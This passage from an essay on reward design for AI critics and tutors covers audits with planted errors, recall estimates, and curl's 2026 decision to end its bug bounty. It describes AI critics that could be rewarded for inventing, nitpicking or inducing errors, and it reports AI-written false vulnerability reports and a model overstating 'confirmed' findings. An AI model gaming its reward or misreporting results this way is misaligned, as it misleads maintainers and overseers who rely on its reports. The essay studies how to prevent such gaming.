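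If only flags on audit pieces count, the developer needs a smaller penalty for false flags than if every flag could earn a reward. Suppose one piece in ten is an audit piece and nobody catches false flags elsewhere, so 10% of false flags are caught. If the critic earned a point for every flag not caught as false, it would take a penalty of 49 points to make it flag only errors it is more than 80% sure of. If only audit pieces count, a penalty of 4 points sets the same threshold, whether one piece in ten is an audit or one in a hundred, as long as the critic can't tell which pieces they are. Training just takes longer with fewer audits. The mix of errors in the audit pieces also has to resemble ordinary work, or the critic will learn to flag too much or too little.

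This removes the reward for inventing errors in ordinary work and for causing them. It also removes the reward for nitpicking, if some clean pieces contain harmless imperfections and the developer counts any flag on those imperfections as false. For a tutor, the equivalent is a simulated learner who has a known misunderstanding, or one who already plays well and needs no correction. The developer would have to follow the simulated learner over many lessons to find out whether the tutor lets the misunderstanding persist.

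Audits can also show how much a critic misses. If it finds 16 of 20 planted bugs, its recall is about 80%. If it also finds 40 genuine bugs, the software probably had about 50, and the critic missed about ten. This overestimates recall if the planted bugs are easier to find, as the single-line bugs in Wei and colleagues' experiment probably were. A critic may also neglect kinds of error that nobody plants, as CriticGPT did.

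Work that is certainly clean is harder to find. Programmers have spent almost 30 years testing and reviewing curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Yet its founder, Stenberg (2026), announced that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 security vulnerabilities, one of them serious. If curl were used as a clean example, a critic that found one of these vulnerabilities would lose points for a correct flag. Someone should therefore check flags on supposedly clean work before penalising the critic, at least when the critic gives specific evidence.

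The auditor must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the work. If he forgets one, he has caused a real error himself.

### Ending the payment

From April 2019, curl's developers offered money for reports of security vulnerabilities (a bug bounty). They paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg considers the bounty a success for most of that time. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people submitted many false reports written by AI systems.

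Curl's developers ended their bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. A developer might spend a long time disproving a false report that took almost no effort to send.

Stenberg had already tried other remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked better, but not well enough. He decided against charging a fee for each report, because international payments and refunds would create more work, and the fee could deter people who had found real vulnerabilities.

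#### What happened to the reports

The number of reports fell at first. In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions and that some false AI reports were still arriving. The developers had also moved reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub, which could have caused the fall. On 1 March they returned to HackerOne but still did not pay for reports.

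The number of reports then rose well above its earlier level, but the reports were better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. At these rates, the developers were confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities as before. They were also handling more reports that did not describe a vulnerability, though many of these described ordinary bugs worth fixing. The workload became so heavy that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

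Better AI tools are at least as likely as the end of the bounty to explain the better reports. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. The bounty also can't fully explain the false reports of 2025. According to figures from HackerOne, other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no comparable increase in reports that year.

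People and AI systems also continued to exaggerate without a bounty. In one batch of 45 findings, Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg also reports that a scan with Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one. Three were false positives and the other was an ordinary bug. A person may exaggerate to gain recognition, and a model may do so because of its training, so ending a bounty doesn't remove every reason to overstate a problem.

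Ending the payment could also lead fewer people to look for errors. This didn't happen to curl, probably because AI tools had made searching so easy. A developer who trains a critic by reinforcement learning must reward it somehow, but he can leave the number of corrections out of the reward. A human tutor can receive a salary, much as Medicare's ordinary contractors received a fixed budget. The tutor then gains nothing by inventing or causing mistakes, but he also earns the same if he misses them.

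### How the designs compare

The table describes each design as if the developer used it alone, but a developer could combine several. For example, they could reward a tutor for learners' later unaided performance and use audits to check what the tutor tells learners in the meantime.

| Design | Invented errors | Nitpicks | Induced errors | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take back the fee for false findings | Still pay if some go unchallenged | Pay little if the fee depends on the size of the error | Still pay | Learners may not recognise or contest a false correction |
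| Reward right verdicts and better revisions | Mostly stop paying | Stop paying | Don't pay in a single round on someone else's work | The critic can give the answer away |
| Pay for later performance without help | Stop paying | Stop paying | Stop paying | The tutor can teach to the test or lose weak learners |
| Let someone else set the problems | Still pay | Still pay | Traps stop, but withholding explanations still pays | The problem-setter can exploit its own reward |
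| Pay only for errors already known | Stop paying if the critic can't recognise audits | Stop paying if the audits count them as false | Stop paying | Planted errors may be unrealistic, and "clean" work may contain real ones |
| End the payment | Earn no money, but may bring recognition | Earn no money, but may bring recognition | Earn no money, but may bring recognition | There is less reason to look for errors |
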